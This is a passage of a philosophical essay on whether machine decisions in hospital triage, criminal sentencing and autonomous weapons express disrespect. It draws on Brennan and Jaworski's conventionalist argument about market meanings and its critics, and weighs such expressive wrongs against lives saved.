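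Public meanings are shared, so participants should also predict how most others in their country would answer. A person might personally see nothing wrong with the robot but know that nearly everyone around her would take it as an insult, just as an atheist can know what spitting on an altar means.

It matters whom the researchers ask. Most participants in the weapons surveys live in countries at peace, and many live in countries more likely to use autonomous weapons than to face them. Jungherr and colleagues point out that their survey didn't include people in active war zones such as Ukraine. A study of sentencing should include people who have stood trial, and a study of triage should include disabled patients, who may notice an insult others miss.

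Researchers could ask the same questions about the robber's sentence, using a biased judge as the comparison, and about the hospital's one free ventilator, using Alabama's old criteria. They could ask them before a court or hospital introduced a program and again several years later. If people saw contempt at first but not once the program was familiar, while its accuracy and the reasons for using it stayed the same, that would be good evidence that its public meaning had changed.

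## If the meaning is conventional, should we change it?

If people can stop seeing contempt in a machine's decisions once they get used to them, a government that wants the machines could try to speed up that change. Sparrow concedes only that such a change would weaken his case. The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski go further and think people often ought to change a meaning that stops them from doing something useful. They were writing about what money should be able to buy, but most of their argument would apply equally to machines.

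### Kidneys and funerals

Many people object to paying kidney donors. Some fear that buyers would exploit the poor, while others say that putting a price on a kidney treats the human body as merchandise. The second complaint is a semiotic objection, because it is based only on what the practice communicates or symbolises. Brennan and Jaworski (2015), in *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, argue that all such objections to markets fail. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

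1. What it means to buy or sell something depends on a society's conventions, which could have been different.
2. We can judge a convention about meaning by what it costs people.
3. If a market would do good and nothing else is wrong with it, a convention that makes the market disrespectful costs people that good.
4. In that case, people have a reason to revise the convention, and the convention gives them no reason to condemn the market.

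They support the first premise with examples from history and anthropology. According to Herodotus, King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks whether they would eat their dead fathers. The Greeks were appalled, because they honoured the dead by burning them. The Callatians, who ate their dead, were just as appalled at the idea of burning them. *The Ethical Significance of Symbolic Meanings* (2015), a blog post on the article, gives other examples. Victorian families honoured the dead by hiring mourners, which most people in the West today would find insulting. Daniel Reeves and Bethany Soule, a couple who pay each other for jobs such as putting the children to bed, say that the payments have made them happier and less resentful.

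The Fore people of Papua New Guinea illustrate the second premise. They too showed respect for dead relatives by eating them, and caught a fatal brain disease from the bodies. Brennan and Jaworski accept that a Fore family who refused to eat the dead would have expressed disrespect, whatever they privately felt. But the convention was killing people who followed it, so the Fore had strong moral grounds to change it. Similarly, some people once thought that anaesthesia showed contempt for God's will and that life insurance showed a wish to profit from death. People gave up these ideas, which had left patients in pain and orphans dependent on charity.

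Brennan and Jaworski then ask us to imagine a market in kidneys that exploits nobody and prevents hundreds of thousands of deaths a year. If Western conventions still made the market disrespectful, they think, those conventions would be as dysfunctional as the Fore's. They claim that the preventable deaths give us a reason to stop counting the sale as an insult, not simply that saving lives outweighs the insult. They add that if a convention proves too hard to change, individuals may ignore it. Doing so will express disrespect, but it will be justified and not merely excused.

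### A program that saves forty patients a year

Rondel (2021), in *Semiotic Limits to Markets Defended*, sums up Brennan and Jaworski's wider position in a slogan: if you may do it for free, you may do it for money. The equivalent for machines would be that if a person may make a decision, a machine may make it instead.

Suppose a hospital's triage program uses the same criterion as its doctors but reads test results more accurately, so that forty more patients survive each year. The hospital answers for its mistakes and gives every family a hearing. But people in the region take the use of a program to mean that nobody cares whether they live. If that meaning is the only objection to the program, rejecting the program because of it would lead to forty more deaths a year. On Brennan and Jaworski's view, people in the region therefore have good reason to change what they take the program to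 mean.

Brennan and Jaworski's argument works only if the machine does better than people. If the program saves exactly the patients the doctors would have saved, nobody dies because of the convention, and there is little reason to revise it beyond saving the doctors' time. So a critic could accept the argument and still think that a machine no better than a person wrongs the people it decides about.

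The parallel is weakest where the people who would benefit from a new meaning aren't the people who feel insulted under the old one. Both sides of a kidney sale agree to it and expect to gain, and the Fore who followed the custom were the ones it made ill. Triage is similar, because hardly anyone knows in advance whether they will get the ventilator, so almost everyone has a reason to want the more accurate program. But the convention against killing by robot was supposed to protect the gunner on the hilltop, and he gains nothing if his enemies decide that such a death is no insult. The townspeople may be safer, and so may farmers on his own side.

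The argument also applies only if there is no other objection to the machine. Most critics of autonomous weapons worry about responsibility or mistakes as well, and changing what the weapons symbolise would not address either concern.

### Two kinds of meaning

Whether a society can revise a meaning depends on what kind of meaning it is. Jonker (2019), in *The Meaning of a Market and the Meaning of "Meaning"*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Paul Grice. Smoke on the horizon can mean fire, because fires cause smoke. It can also mean war tomorrow, if people have agreed to use smoke as a call to arms. They could agree on a different signal for war, but they can't decide that smoke no longer indicates fire.

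Jonker thinks this creates a dilemma for critics of markets. If a sale merely indicates something bad, as smoke indicates fire, nobody can revise its meaning, but then the objection is to the bad thing and not to the message. If the sale has a bad meaning by convention, the objection is to the message, but Brennan and Jaworski can ask why we don't change the convention.

The ministers who bought an autonomous weapon because they disliked signing orders fall on the first side of this dilemma. Their purchase indicates that they don't take killing seriously, and it would still indicate this in a society where everyone found robots charming. The claim that robots treat people like vermin falls on the second side if it rests only on how people see robots. Jonker uses "express" only for conventional meanings, but Anderson and Pildes use it more broadly, and in their sense the ministers also express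 indifference. This kind of expressive wrong can escape Brennan and Jaworski's argument because it depends on the ministers' reasons.

The two kinds of meaning are harder to separate than the smoke example suggests, because what an act indicates can depend on a convention. Managers who knew what the wristbands meant to patients and kept them anyway showed indifference, but keeping the bands showed this only because they had that meaning. If the bands later lost that meaning, other managers could use them innocently, though the first managers would still have been callous.

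### Choosing the substitute

Sparks argues in *Can't Buy Me Love* that part of what a purchase expresses isn't conventional. Buyers can have any attitude toward what they buy, but by choosing it they express a preference for it. That becomes a problem when the thing for sale is a substitute for something money can't buy. Admiration is a response to qualities that someone finds admirable, so a man who pays for praise isn't getting admiration. If he could have earned admiration but regularly pays for praise instead, he shows that he doesn't value admiration properly.

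The inference holds only under some conditions, since eating a hamburger doesn't show that someone prefers hamburgers to his family. Sparks requires that the substitute resemble the real thing and displace it, and that the real thing be available without unreasonable expense or effort. A bought vote displaces the real thing because someone who has sold her vote can't also give it freely, whereas someone who buys an acknowledgement in a book might also get one for helpful comments.

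Criminal sentencing can meet all of these conditions. Condemnation, like admiration, is a response to reasons. Six years from a program that nobody understands looks the same as six years from a judge who weighed the robbery, and the program's sentence takes the place of the judge's. If a country has plenty of good judges, using the program anyway suggests that the country doesn't much care whether its sentences condemn anyone. Changing what people think of software wouldn't alter this.

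Brennan and Jaworski's answer to Sparks, *Come On, Come On, Love Me for the Money* (2018), argues in part that it's unclear whether the ways people come to give their love are better than buying it. A similar point is fair about courts. If the only judges available gave Black defendants sentences twice as long as white ones, a state could choose software without thinking any less of condemnation. Sparks's reply therefore holds for sentencing only where the human alternative is decent. It applies less well to triage, because a place in the queue was never supposed to be a response to what someone had done, and a doctor can still care for a patient whom a program has ranked.

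Sparks also considers the reply that a purchase that does no damage can't show a bad attitude. He compares this to defending someone who casually drops a bowling ball from a fourth-floor window. Even if the ball hits no one, the person who dropped it has shown that he doesn't care about the pedestrians. An army that never checks whether its weapon can recognise surrender shows the same lack of care, even if no enemy ever tries to surrender to it.

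### The joke and the pie

In *Expressive Objections to Markets*, Layman (2016) accepts that a bad symbol alone is no reason to condemn a market. He thinks many critics instead object that selling certain things embodies the wrong stance towards them. Suppose a father bakes his son a pie. If the son treats it as a gift, he will see a reason to thank his father and will put it somewhere clean. His behaviour embodies that stance without symbolising anything. Likewise, people who auction children may be treating them as things with a price, whatever anyone takes an auction to mean.

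Layman imagines a culture in which cruelty to one's mother symbolises strength and independence. A man there who tells a cruel joke about his mother still disrespects her, although everyone around him sees something noble in it. In *Dr. Seuss vs Daniel Layman*, Brennan replies for himself and Jaworski that they can't tell how this differs from the objections they have already dealt with. But the joke seems to show a difference, because the man's neighbours could change what cruelty symbolises without making it kind.

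Layman's reply applies to machines more fully than any other, because it concerns how the people in charge treat someone in their deliberations. The pie example also suggests how to tell whether they treat him as a person. A ministry that regards the gunner as a person will see reasons to test whether people can surrender to its weapon, to identify him after his death and to return his body. If these things never occur to anyone there, the ministry is treating him as an obstacle. But a ministry that does them all and still uses an autonomous weapon hasn't obviously taken the wrong stance. A critic who condemns its use of the weapon would have to argue that the gunner is owed a final decision made by a person. Layman leaves such moral questions open, and says only that facts about symbols can't settle them.

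### What the decision is for

Rondel agrees that markets have no essential meaning, but points out that this is true of almost everything. He imagines philosophers who defend "Lotteries Without Limits", the view that it is acceptable to hand out anything at random. If someone objected to choosing sexual partners by lottery, these philosophers would reply that the objection only reflected how our culture happened to feel about lotteries. Rondel thinks we should instead ask first what a good is and how people ought to value it, and only then whether a market or a lottery lets them value it that way.

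For machines, this means asking what a decision is for. A Nobel Prize in Literature expresses other people's admiration, so it would no longer be the same thing if someone had bought it, and not quite the same if a program had picked the winner and no one had read her books. A criminal sentence is like the prize if its purpose is to express how wrong the crime was. A ventilator is different because it pumps the same air into a patient's lungs however she came to have it.

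That difference affects what counts as a benefit. Rondel quotes Elizabeth Anderson, who wrote the expressive theory of law with Pildes and is one of the market critics Brennan and Jaworski discuss. She argues that one way of providing a good can be more efficient than another only if both provide the same good. Software that sentences robbers in seconds isn't a faster way of condemning them if it doesn't condemn them. But a program that saves forty more patients is clearly better at saving patients, so Rondel's reply does little to support the objection to machine triage. Its implications for war are unclear. If the purpose of killing the gunner is to stop the shelling, a robot serves that purpose as well as a pilot does. A critic would have to say that killing in war is also something people should do only to one another as persons, which returns us to Nagel's requirement.

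Rondel also distinguishes single sales from institutions built around selling. Someone who opposes a market in surrogate motherhood could allow one sale to avert a disaster. Similarly, letting a program rank patients for one night in an overwhelmed hospital expresses little about how the country regards the sick. It would express more if the health service stopped training anyone to make these decisions. Rondel doesn't say how many sales make an institution, and it is equally hard to say how many nights would make a practice. But the distinction lets critics object to a permanent system without objecting to every emergency use.

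He also wonders why Brennan and Jaworski expect their test to favour markets. If a convention's bad consequences can oblige us to approve of something we now find insulting, they could also oblige us to find insulting something we now approve of. For example, patients who think a computer's verdict is always fair might never question a misreading of their scans, and some might die as a result. Under the same test, such patients should start taking a little offence at the computer's verdicts.

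### When the message does other damage

David Dick's *Impure Semiotic Objections to Markets* argues that the most convincing objections of this kind are impure, meaning they claim that the message causes, constitutes or involves some other wrong. If elderly patients from the minority in the wristband example see the bands and stay away from the hospital, the message causes deaths. If a court reserves its judges for defendants with their own lawyers, the public message that poor defendants matter less may be part of what makes them second-class citizens.

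Jonker replies that even an impure objection presupposes a message, so we could still solve the problem by changing the convention. That is true in the long run, but the patients may die before the wristbands' meaning changes. Dick's reply is therefore still an objection to using a machine before then. It also limits when we may ignore a convention that is too hard to change. Brennan and Jaworski allow this only where there are no other worries, such as harm to others, and here the message itself harms people.

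### Respect and its forms

Brennan and Jaworski don't think respect itself is a convention. In a passage that Caplan (2015) quotes from their book, they say the Greeks and the Callatians agreed that they had to signal respect for their dead fathers, but used different rituals to do it. Asking which ritual was correct, they say, is a bit like asking whether English or French is correct. Sparrow says something similar about enemy corpses. On both accounts, a society can change how it shows respect, but it can't abolish the duty to show it.

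This two-level view limits what their argument can achieve. When the Fore stopped eating their dead, they still had a duty to honour them and needed another way to do it. Similarly, if a country decides that people facing prison no longer need a human judge to choose their sentence, it has to ask how else it will show them that they matter. It might have a judge visit each prisoner to explain the sentence and hear her response. If it dropped the judge and put nothing in his place, it would have stopped showing prisoners that they matter, rather than changed how it does so.

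The comparison with languages also shows why an institution can have a reason to use a particular form for now. It doesn't matter whether a country speaks English or French, but someone who wants people to understand him has to speak the language they know. As long as people think a human decision shows respect, an institution that wants to show respect has a reason to have a human decide. That reason would disappear if everyone learned a different way of showing respect.

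Some forms are harder to replace because they do more than express a meaning. A friend who sits with someone in hospital gives up an afternoon and finds out how she is. He could agree with her in advance that an automatic daily text message would mean the same thing, but the message wouldn't take up his afternoon or tell him how she is. Jonker suggests that birthday presents probably acquired their meaning because giving one costs something, although a cheap present now counts too. A judge who spends a morning on the robber's case may both show that it is worth a morning and notice something about her that isn't in the file.

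This creates a difficulty for testing each form of respect by the burden it imposes. Suppose a health service replaces human triage because it is slow, then stops having doctors explain refusals to save time, and finally stops sending letters of condolence. Each change might pass the test if other forms of respect remained at the time. But by the end none would be left, or only those that take no effort and so show very little respect. Brennan and Jaworski could answer that losing every way of showing respect is itself a burden. That seems right, but then we have to judge a convention together with the others that people still have.

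So the two-level view gives a strong reason to have some way of showing respect, but usually only a temporary reason to keep a particular one. Critics who say humans must always make the decision would have to show that this does something no other way of showing respect could. That is easier to argue for sentencing, where choosing the term is part of condemning the crime, than for triage, where a doctor can show her patients respect in many other ways.

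### Who may change a meaning?

Because Reeves and Soule were the only people involved, they could agree that paying for bedtime was no insult. A husband who announced this to an unwilling wife would still insult her. An army that declares its robots respectful is in much the same position. It can change what its own citizens think about robots, but the gunner belongs to another society and may never hear of the change.

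Changing the meaning doesn't require the consent of everyone who feels insulted. Many white passengers in Montgomery probably felt that sharing seats with Black passengers was beneath them, and nobody needed their permission to desegregate the buses. They were defending a convention that ranked them above other people, while the minority patients with the wristbands are asking only not to be ranked below others. People in the patients' position have a much better claim to a say, particularly if others want to change the meaning for convenience.

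Courts and hospitals can consult the people they serve, including former prisoners and disabled patients. Armies can't consult their enemies as easily, but two governments could agree on rules for using autonomous weapons against each other's soldiers, and that agreement would also settle what the weapons mean. A treaty could instead establish the opposite meaning by banning the weapons as degrading. In both cases, the soldiers' own governments would have helped decide.

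An institution can sometimes remove an offensive symbol instead of changing what people think it means. *The Symbolic Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate* distinguishes symbolism that designers could remove from symbolism that people could reform. The hospital with the wristbands could keep the scores on a computer, which would be much easier than persuading elderly patients to forget what numbered bands used to mean. Brennan and Jaworski's argument seems to support removal in such cases, since it secures the same benefit with less burden on the people who were insulted.

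Where removal is impossible, it matters whom the machines are used on first. If a country tries out sentencing software on defendants who can't afford a lawyer, people may associate the software with that insult for decades. Legislators who really believe that being sentenced by software is no insult could start with the crimes that people like themselves commit.

### People treated under the old meaning

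Suppose the hospital installs its program this year, while most people still take it as a slight, and Mina loses the ventilator. If nobody sees the program that way by 2050, that won't change how the hospital treated her. Similarly, a man whose neighbours called him a vile name in 1950 was no less insulted because the word later became harmless.

Even if the hospital was right to install the program, it may still owe Mina something. A doctor who misses a friend's wedding to treat an accident victim has done the right thing, but she should still explain herself to the friend. By Brennan and Jaworski's own account, people who ignore a convention before it changes do express disrespect, although they are justified. The hospital should therefore tell patients beforehand what it is doing and why, and show them respect in ways they already recognise. For example, a doctor could sit down with Mina's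 family. If the hospital skips these steps because later hospitals will be able to, it is using its first patients to educate everyone else.

Institutions should also tell the truth about the past. If a hospital introduced its program out of indifference and patients later grew to like it, the managers shouldn't describe the early complaints as a misunderstanding, because the patients who complained had correctly recognized the hospital's indifference.

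### Getting used to it

When people stopped seeing an insult in anaesthesia, they gave up a mistaken or merely conventional association and lost nothing. But people can also get used to real disrespect, as they once did to men's compliments in American offices. Layman makes the same point about a proposed market for betting on terrorist attacks. If such bets are morally ugly, a culture that came to accept them would have become worse.

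Only some critics of machines can consistently worry about dulled perception. If killing someone with a robot is disrespectful purely because people see it that way, as in Sparrow's argument from convention, then it stops being disrespectful once they stop seeing it that way, and there is no disrespect for them to overlook. A critic who fears that we would be getting used to something terrible must believe that the gunner has a claim that doesn't depend on convention, such as a claim to have a person decide that he should die.

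We can't tell which of the two has happened from frequent use, or from a survey showing that fewer people object than before. It would help to know who changed their minds. Patients who had been under anaesthetic could say whether they felt insulted, but the people an autonomous weapon kills can't. The crews who launch it have an obvious interest in feeling comfortable, so survivors of attacks and the families of those killed would be better witnesses.

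We could also see what happens when people re-examine something they have stopped noticing. Learning more about anaesthesia doesn't revive the idea that it insults God, but the office compliments looked worse once people examined them. If people who had lived with autonomous weapons for twenty years learned how their army had tested the weapons, and what the army did when a wounded man was lying in front of one, some might still be comfortable with them, while others might realise they had only stopped asking questions.

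## How much should an expressive wrong count against lives saved?

A society might take decades to stop seeing machine decisions as insulting, and in the meantime people could die because a hospital or an army kept human deciders who made more mistakes. Critics who believe the machine really would wrong people have to say how much that wrong matters. The question did not need an answer in the matched cases, where the human and the machine get the same results. When the machine saves more lives, there are roughly four answers.

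### Four positions

The strictest answer is that nobody may commit an expressive wrong to save lives, however many. *Persons and Consequences* (1979), a review of the legal philosopher Charles Fried, quotes his more general claim that we must do no wrong even if it would reduce suffering or prevent worse wrongs by other people. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* suggests why someone might apply this to machines. It says the concern is that moral agents owe one another respect, not that death by robot is a more horrible outcome than death by human hand. If so, we can't treat an insult as a small harm to be added to a total.

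Anyone who treats the expressive wrong as absolute has to accept any number of deaths to avoid it. A defender of a complete ban on autonomous weapons, writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, admits that the ban would be hard to choose if the weapons reduced casualties by even 10 per cent. The reply is that military strategy causes most unlawful deaths, so armies could save those lives by changing their strategy. That may be true, but an army could change its strategy and use the weapons too, so the ban would still mean losing any additional lives the weapons would have saved.

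Expressive theories do not require this absolutism. Anderson and Pildes distinguish their view from what they call "vulgar deontology", which forbids certain types of act regardless of the consequences.

A more moderate view is that expressive wrongs are forbidden unless enough lives are at stake. Thomas Nagel took a similar view of absolute restrictions in general. He thought we should keep to them unless the reasons for breaking them are overwhelmingly strong and certain, and that someone who faces such reasons may do wrong whatever they choose. Even Fried thought it would be fanatical to refuse to kill one innocent person if the killing would save a whole nation.

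A threshold is hard to locate. If saving 1,000 lives is enough to justify the wrong and saving 999 is not, a single life decides whether the program is permissible. Defenders can reply that many boundaries are vague, but a worse problem is that the answer can depend on who makes the decision. Suppose that the threshold is around 1,000 lives and that 100 hospitals could each save twelve more patients with a triage program. If each hospital decides for itself, none may be permitted to install the program. If a health minister decides for all of them, she may be permitted to install it because she would save 1,200 patients. It is hard to believe that the wrong to each patient depends on who decides.

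Someone could avoid thresholds by weighing an expressive wrong against other considerations, so that it always counts for something but can be outweighed if enough lives are at stake. Anderson and Pildes mention Robert Nozick as an ally because he wanted the theory of rational choice to recognise the "symbolic utility" of an act as well as the value of what it causes. On a view like this, insults can be weighed against lives at some rate, even if nobody knows exactly what it is. That makes the view easy to apply but also a little disturbing, since a government may insult as many people as it likes if it saves enough others. It also implies that enough small insults can outweigh a death.

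The last position is that expressive wrongs matter only through their effects. Utilitarians hold it, and Matthew Adler's doubts about the moral importance of a law's meaning are consistent with it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took a related view in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996). He thought governments could reasonably pass laws to make a statement, but should base their support for the statement partly on a plausible judgment about its effects on social norms. Someone who wants to ban flag burning to show respect for the flag, for example, should care whether the ban would lead more people to burn flags. Unlike the utilitarians, Sunstein doesn't deny that a statement can have some value in itself.

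People who care only about effects can still object to a machine. If a triage program led a generation of doctors to think of patients as scores, it might eventually cause more deaths than it prevented. But they have no grounds to object on behalf of King Rex's victims, who suffer no harm, or of a gunner who never learns what killed him.

These positions have different implications in two invented cases. In the first, a triage program decides for 10,000 patients, and 12 more survive than would have if doctors had decided. In the second, an autonomous weapon kills the same 200 fighters that pilots would have killed, but 10 fewer civilians. The table assumes that the machine commits one expressive wrong against each patient or fighter, though earlier arguments gave reason to doubt this, especially in triage.

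| Position | Triage: 10,000 wrongs, 12 lives | War: 200 wrongs, 10 lives |
|---|---|---|
| Never traded for lives | Keep the doctors | Keep the pilots |
| Yields above a threshold | Keep the doctors unless 12 lives are enough | Keep the pilots unless 10 lives are enough |
| One cost among others | Keep the doctors if each wrong is at least 1/833 as bad as a death | Keep the pilots if each wrong is at least 1/20 as bad as a death |
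| Matters only through effects | Use the program unless its message does more harm than it prevents | Use the weapon unless its message does more harm than it prevents |

### Ten thousand patients

If the hospital refuses the program, it spares 10,000 people an insult and lets 12 more of them die. It therefore treats 833 expressive wrongs as at least as bad as one death. Put like that, the refusal sounds plainly wrong, because few people would say that sparing 833 people an insult justified letting a patient die.

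If the risk is the same for everyone, twelve more deaths among 10,000 people means that keeping the doctors raises each patient's risk of dying by 0.12 percentage points. We could ask someone who might need treatment whether she would accept that increase in return for having a person decide.

It wouldn't be crazy for a patient to accept a 0.12 per cent greater risk of death to have a human decide. The New York Review of Books reports that American regulators value a "statistical life" at about $10 million, which is a way of pricing small reductions in the risk of death, not a person. At that rate, avoiding a 0.12 per cent risk is worth about $12,000. Some couples spend more than that on a wedding, mostly for what it expresses. But a patient could also refuse the extra risk, and it is doubtful that most would accept it, because Formosa and colleagues found only a small difference in perceived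 respect when an AI rather than a human refused people a ventilator.

A health service could ask people, before they fell ill, whether they wanted doctors or the program to decide. If nearly everyone wanted doctors, a hospital that kept them would be following its patients' wishes, not letting twelve people die for the sake of a symbol. But it would be odd for the hospital to refuse the program out of respect for patients if nearly all of them wanted it, since that would expose them to a greater risk of death to spare them an insult they didn't mind. And someone who chose the program knowing what it does can hardly complain that using it treats her as if her life didn't matter.

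This works because the people who bear the insult also get the extra safety. Each patient can weigh her own chance of dying against her own wish for a human decision, so nobody has to compare one person's death with another's humiliation. Even philosophers who refuse to add up lives could accept the result, because the program gives every patient a better chance of surviving. John Taurek, for example, argued that if we can save either one person or many, the numbers give us no reason to save the many. Sanders explains that Taurek wanted to toss a coin to express equal concern, even if there were ten billion people on one side.

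Patients may not share the extra risk equally. Suppose that all twelve deaths would occur among 1,000 patients with a muscle disease that makes their test results hard to read. Their extra risk is 1.2 per cent, while the other 9,000 patients face none. If the 9,000 outvote them and keep the doctors, the majority get the human decision they like while the 1,000 bear all the extra risk. The average extra risk of 0.12 per cent would be a poor guide to whether this was fair.

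Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives*, reports that British radiation regulators argued for spending more to prevent the same total exposure when each person's dose was higher. They were willing to save fewer lives overall to keep a few people from bearing most of the danger. A hospital could follow the same principle by giving the patients with the muscle disease a veto, or at least by using the program for them.

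Linnerooth also reports an objection from the philosopher and economist John Broome that asking people in advance exploits their ignorance of who is going to die. All 10,000 might agree to keep the doctors when each faces a risk of 0.12 per cent, but none of the twelve who die would have agreed if she had known she was one of them. Broome doubts that knowing the victims' names can make so much difference.

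Accepting a risk in advance does seem to make some difference. A man who cycles to work hasn't agreed to be killed by a lorry, but he has accepted a small risk of it in return for something he wants. If he is killed, his brother would be wrong to say he had been tricked. But the man couldn't reasonably accept the same terms for someone else. Linnerooth defends valuing deaths in advance where the risks are small but not where they are large, and 0.12 per cent is probably small enough. Broome's objection is still a useful warning to hospitals that patients' agreement isn't worth much if they are told about a tiny risk but not that about twelve people will die.

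Patients will also disagree. A hospital can't give Ruth a doctor and Mina a program when both need the same ventilator, so it has to use one method for everyone. Someone who voted for doctors might still feel slighted when the program ranks her, and children and people with advanced dementia may not be able to vote at all. But a patient who loses a fair vote is in a better position than one nobody asked. Her neighbours considered whether a human decision was worth the risk, counted her vote equally with theirs, and most of them will face the same program if they fall ill.

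### Two hundred fighters

In the war example, the army that refuses the weapon spares 200 fighters an insult but kills ten more civilians. It avoids 20 insults for each extra civilian death, a ratio far less favourable to the critic than the one in triage.

This is awkward for anyone who weighs expressive wrongs against other harms. Suppose each wrong is a hundredth as bad as a death. Then the program's 10,000 wrongs are as bad as 100 deaths, and the hospital should keep its doctors. The weapon's 200 wrongs are only as bad as two deaths, so the army should use it. Yet campaigners usually object much more strongly to autonomous weapons than to triage programs. To justify refusing the weapon and accepting the program by weighing harms, they would have to think the insult to a fighter is more than forty times as bad as the insult to a patient.

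They might well think so. The program ranks people whom the hospital is trying to save, and most of them may get treated, whereas the weapon's victims all die. If being killed like vermin is a grave indignity and being ranked by a computer is a minor one, a factor of forty isn't absurd. But that factor needs a justification other than the fighters' deaths, because they die in both versions and only the manner differs.

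Someone who refuses to add up wrongs will probably find the case for the weapon even stronger, because the twenty insults happen to twenty different men. If we compare people one at a time, each civilian stands to lose her life, while each fighter stands to lose only the respect involved in being killed by a person. It's hard to see how his complaint could be more serious than hers.

Consent can't settle the matter for either the critic or the army here, because the weapon would benefit the civilians but wrong the fighters. The civilians would presumably want the weapon, but they can't forgive an insult to the fighters. The fighters could say that they would prefer human pilots and that the risk to civilians was acceptable, but they have no right to accept that risk for other people. No single person can weigh the insult against the danger, as each patient could.

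Some fighters might waive their complaint. A gunner whose family lives in the next village might prefer that the enemy use the accurate robot, whatever its use expressed about him. If both governments agreed by treaty to use such weapons, that might be a bit like his consenting. But his reason doesn't apply to a fighter from another province who has nobody there, and in most wars neither side will ask for consent.

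Even the civilians' agreement would count for less than it seems. Sparrow discusses a claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which did more damage. Defenders of autonomous weapons could argue that civilians would consent to robots for the same reason. Sparrow thinks such consent is coerced, because the attackers are in effect making people choose between danger from robots and greater danger from human troops. People who did nothing to bring about the war never agreed to either.

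Sparrow seems right that this kind of consent can't make an attack legitimate. If a burglar asks me whether to break a window or the door, my answer doesn't permit the burglary. But if I choose the window and he breaks the door anyway, he does me an extra wrong. Likewise, if the attack on the hilltop is going ahead, it matters that the villagers would rather the army used the weapon less likely to kill them. Their preference isn't consent, as Sparrow says, but it reflects what they have at stake.

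### The weight of public revulsion

How bad the insult is depends partly on where it comes from. Sparrow thinks most people are revolted by the idea of killing by robot and that this revulsion helps make the killing disrespectful. A philosopher who replied to him in 2022 agreed that such feelings deserve some weight but argued that they deserve little.

According to the reply, we can still have a reason to follow a convention of respect that we think is based on superstition. Suppose a nation at war believes copper contaminates the soul, and begs its enemies not to use ammunition containing it. If the enemies have other ammunition that works just as well, they should use that. Ignoring the request would show that they didn't care about the people who made it. But if the nation begged its enemies to send only soldiers of its own race, the request would deserve no weight, because it would express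 contempt for everyone else.

But following conventions is only one way of showing respect for people, and not the most important. Someone brought up never to touch strangers with his left hand should still use both hands to pull a woman out of a burning car. An army also shouldn't avoid copper if using it would end the war sooner and with much less suffering. On this view, the convention and the rescue both matter because respect for people matters, and a rescue usually serves that respect better.

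That seems right about left hands, but the example is easy. The rules about mutilating corpses are also partly conventional, and few people think breaking them is trivial. Sparrow and his critics disagree about whether killing by robot is more like touching someone with the wrong hand or more like mutilating a corpse.

The argument from revulsion can also change who is said to be wronged. Sparrow is concerned with disrespect to the fighter. If the complaint is instead that the army has ignored the feelings of people who find robots revolting, then it has mostly slighted members of the public, who are in no danger. Their feelings might count for something in a vote about defence policy, but it would be strange if a government could justify ten more deaths in a foreign village by saying that the alternative would have upset its own citizens. If we added up such feelings, those of a large enough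 country could outweigh the lives of any number of villagers.

It isn't clear how many people feel this revulsion. Only about 40 per cent of respondents in the 2020 Ipsos poll both opposed autonomous weapons and said that the weapons would cross a moral line, and some of those respondents may have meant something other than revulsion.

### What refusing the machine expresses

An institution that refuses a safer machine can also express something about the people who die as a result, so expression may belong on both sides of a comparison that has so far set it against lives.

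Jenkins and Purves claim only that using autonomous weapons needn't be disrespectful if they would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would. A defender of the weapons could go further and argue that not using them would disrespect the civilians.

Imagine that a commander meets the families of the ten people his pilots killed in the village. He tells them that he had a weapon that would probably have spared their relatives, but he decided not to use it because being killed by a machine would have insulted the men who were shelling the town. The families could fairly ask what that decision expressed about the worth of their children. If the test is whether somebody who cared about them would have accepted his reason, he may well have failed it.

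Fried made a similar criticism of symbolic rescue in *An Anatomy of Values* (1970). People often spend far more to save a trapped miner than on safety measures that would save several miners later. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012) gives the example of Jessica McClure, a child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. Her family received $700,000 in donations. One defence of such rescues is that they symbolise how much a society values human life. Fried thought it odd to symbolise our concern for life by doing less than we could to save it.

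A rescue has some value as a symbol. *The rule of rescue* (2003) suggests that rescues reinforce people's belief that they live in a community that values life, though it also calls favouring identifiable people unfair to the rest. If this belief makes people kinder to one another, someone who cares only about effects can count it as a benefit. But the belief would rest partly on a mistake, because a community that lets three miners die next year to make a show of saving one today values its own feelings about life at least as much as the lives. Linnerooth quotes the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who asked whether people who depart from the policy that saves the most lives are "murdering statistical lives".

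Fried's criticism is very damaging to one version of the case against machines. Sparrow says that sending a robot to kill expresses disrespect for the value of an individual human life. If the point of sending a pilot is to show that human life is valuable, then sending him when he will kill ten more people than the robot would is at least as odd as Fried's rescue. The same goes for a hospital that loses twelve patients by keeping its doctors to show how much it values its patients' lives.

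Fried's point does less damage if the human decision expresses something other than concern for life. People spend money on funerals that could save lives if they gave it to a hospital, but they do it to honour the dead person, not to keep her alive. A critic could likewise say that a human decision acknowledges the fighter as a person, and that this is worth doing even though it doesn't make anyone safer. Fried's point then doesn't show that the critic is confused, but it leaves the question of how much the acknowledgement is worth, and we would think badly of a family that spent the money for one child's operation on another child's funeral.

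Someone can also refuse to save a life and still value it. Suppose the police catch a kidnapper and could find his victim by torturing him, but they refuse, and the victim dies. They refused because torture would wrong the kidnapper, not because they thought her life was worthless. Someone who believes that the robot wrongs the fighter can likewise tell the families in the village that he left it at home because using it would have been wrong, not because their children didn't matter.

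The reversal argument can't settle the question alone. Refusing the weapon doesn't insult the civilians if using it would wrong the fighter gravely enough to be impermissible, but refusing it looks callous if that wrong is slight. The argument does show that critics of machines can't present the army's choice as one between expressing respect and saving lives, as they often seem to, because saving lives can also express respect.

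### Wronging people and failing to save them

The kidnapping example contains the critic's best answer. Most of us think wronging someone is different from failing to save someone. A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Each of the five has as much to lose as he does, but she would wrong him by killing him, whereas she would only fail to save them by refusing. If using a machine wrongs the people it decides about, a critic can say that an institution must not use one, even though using it would save more lives.

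This explains how someone could agree that death is much worse than an insult and still refuse the machine. The commander can say that he isn't weighing the fighters' dignity against the villagers' lives, because he would be committing a wrong against the fighters, whereas he would be failing to prevent the villagers' deaths. It also reconciles Fried's two views. Fried could criticise rescuers who save fewer people than they might, since they are choosing among ways of helping, and still insist that nobody may do wrong to help more.

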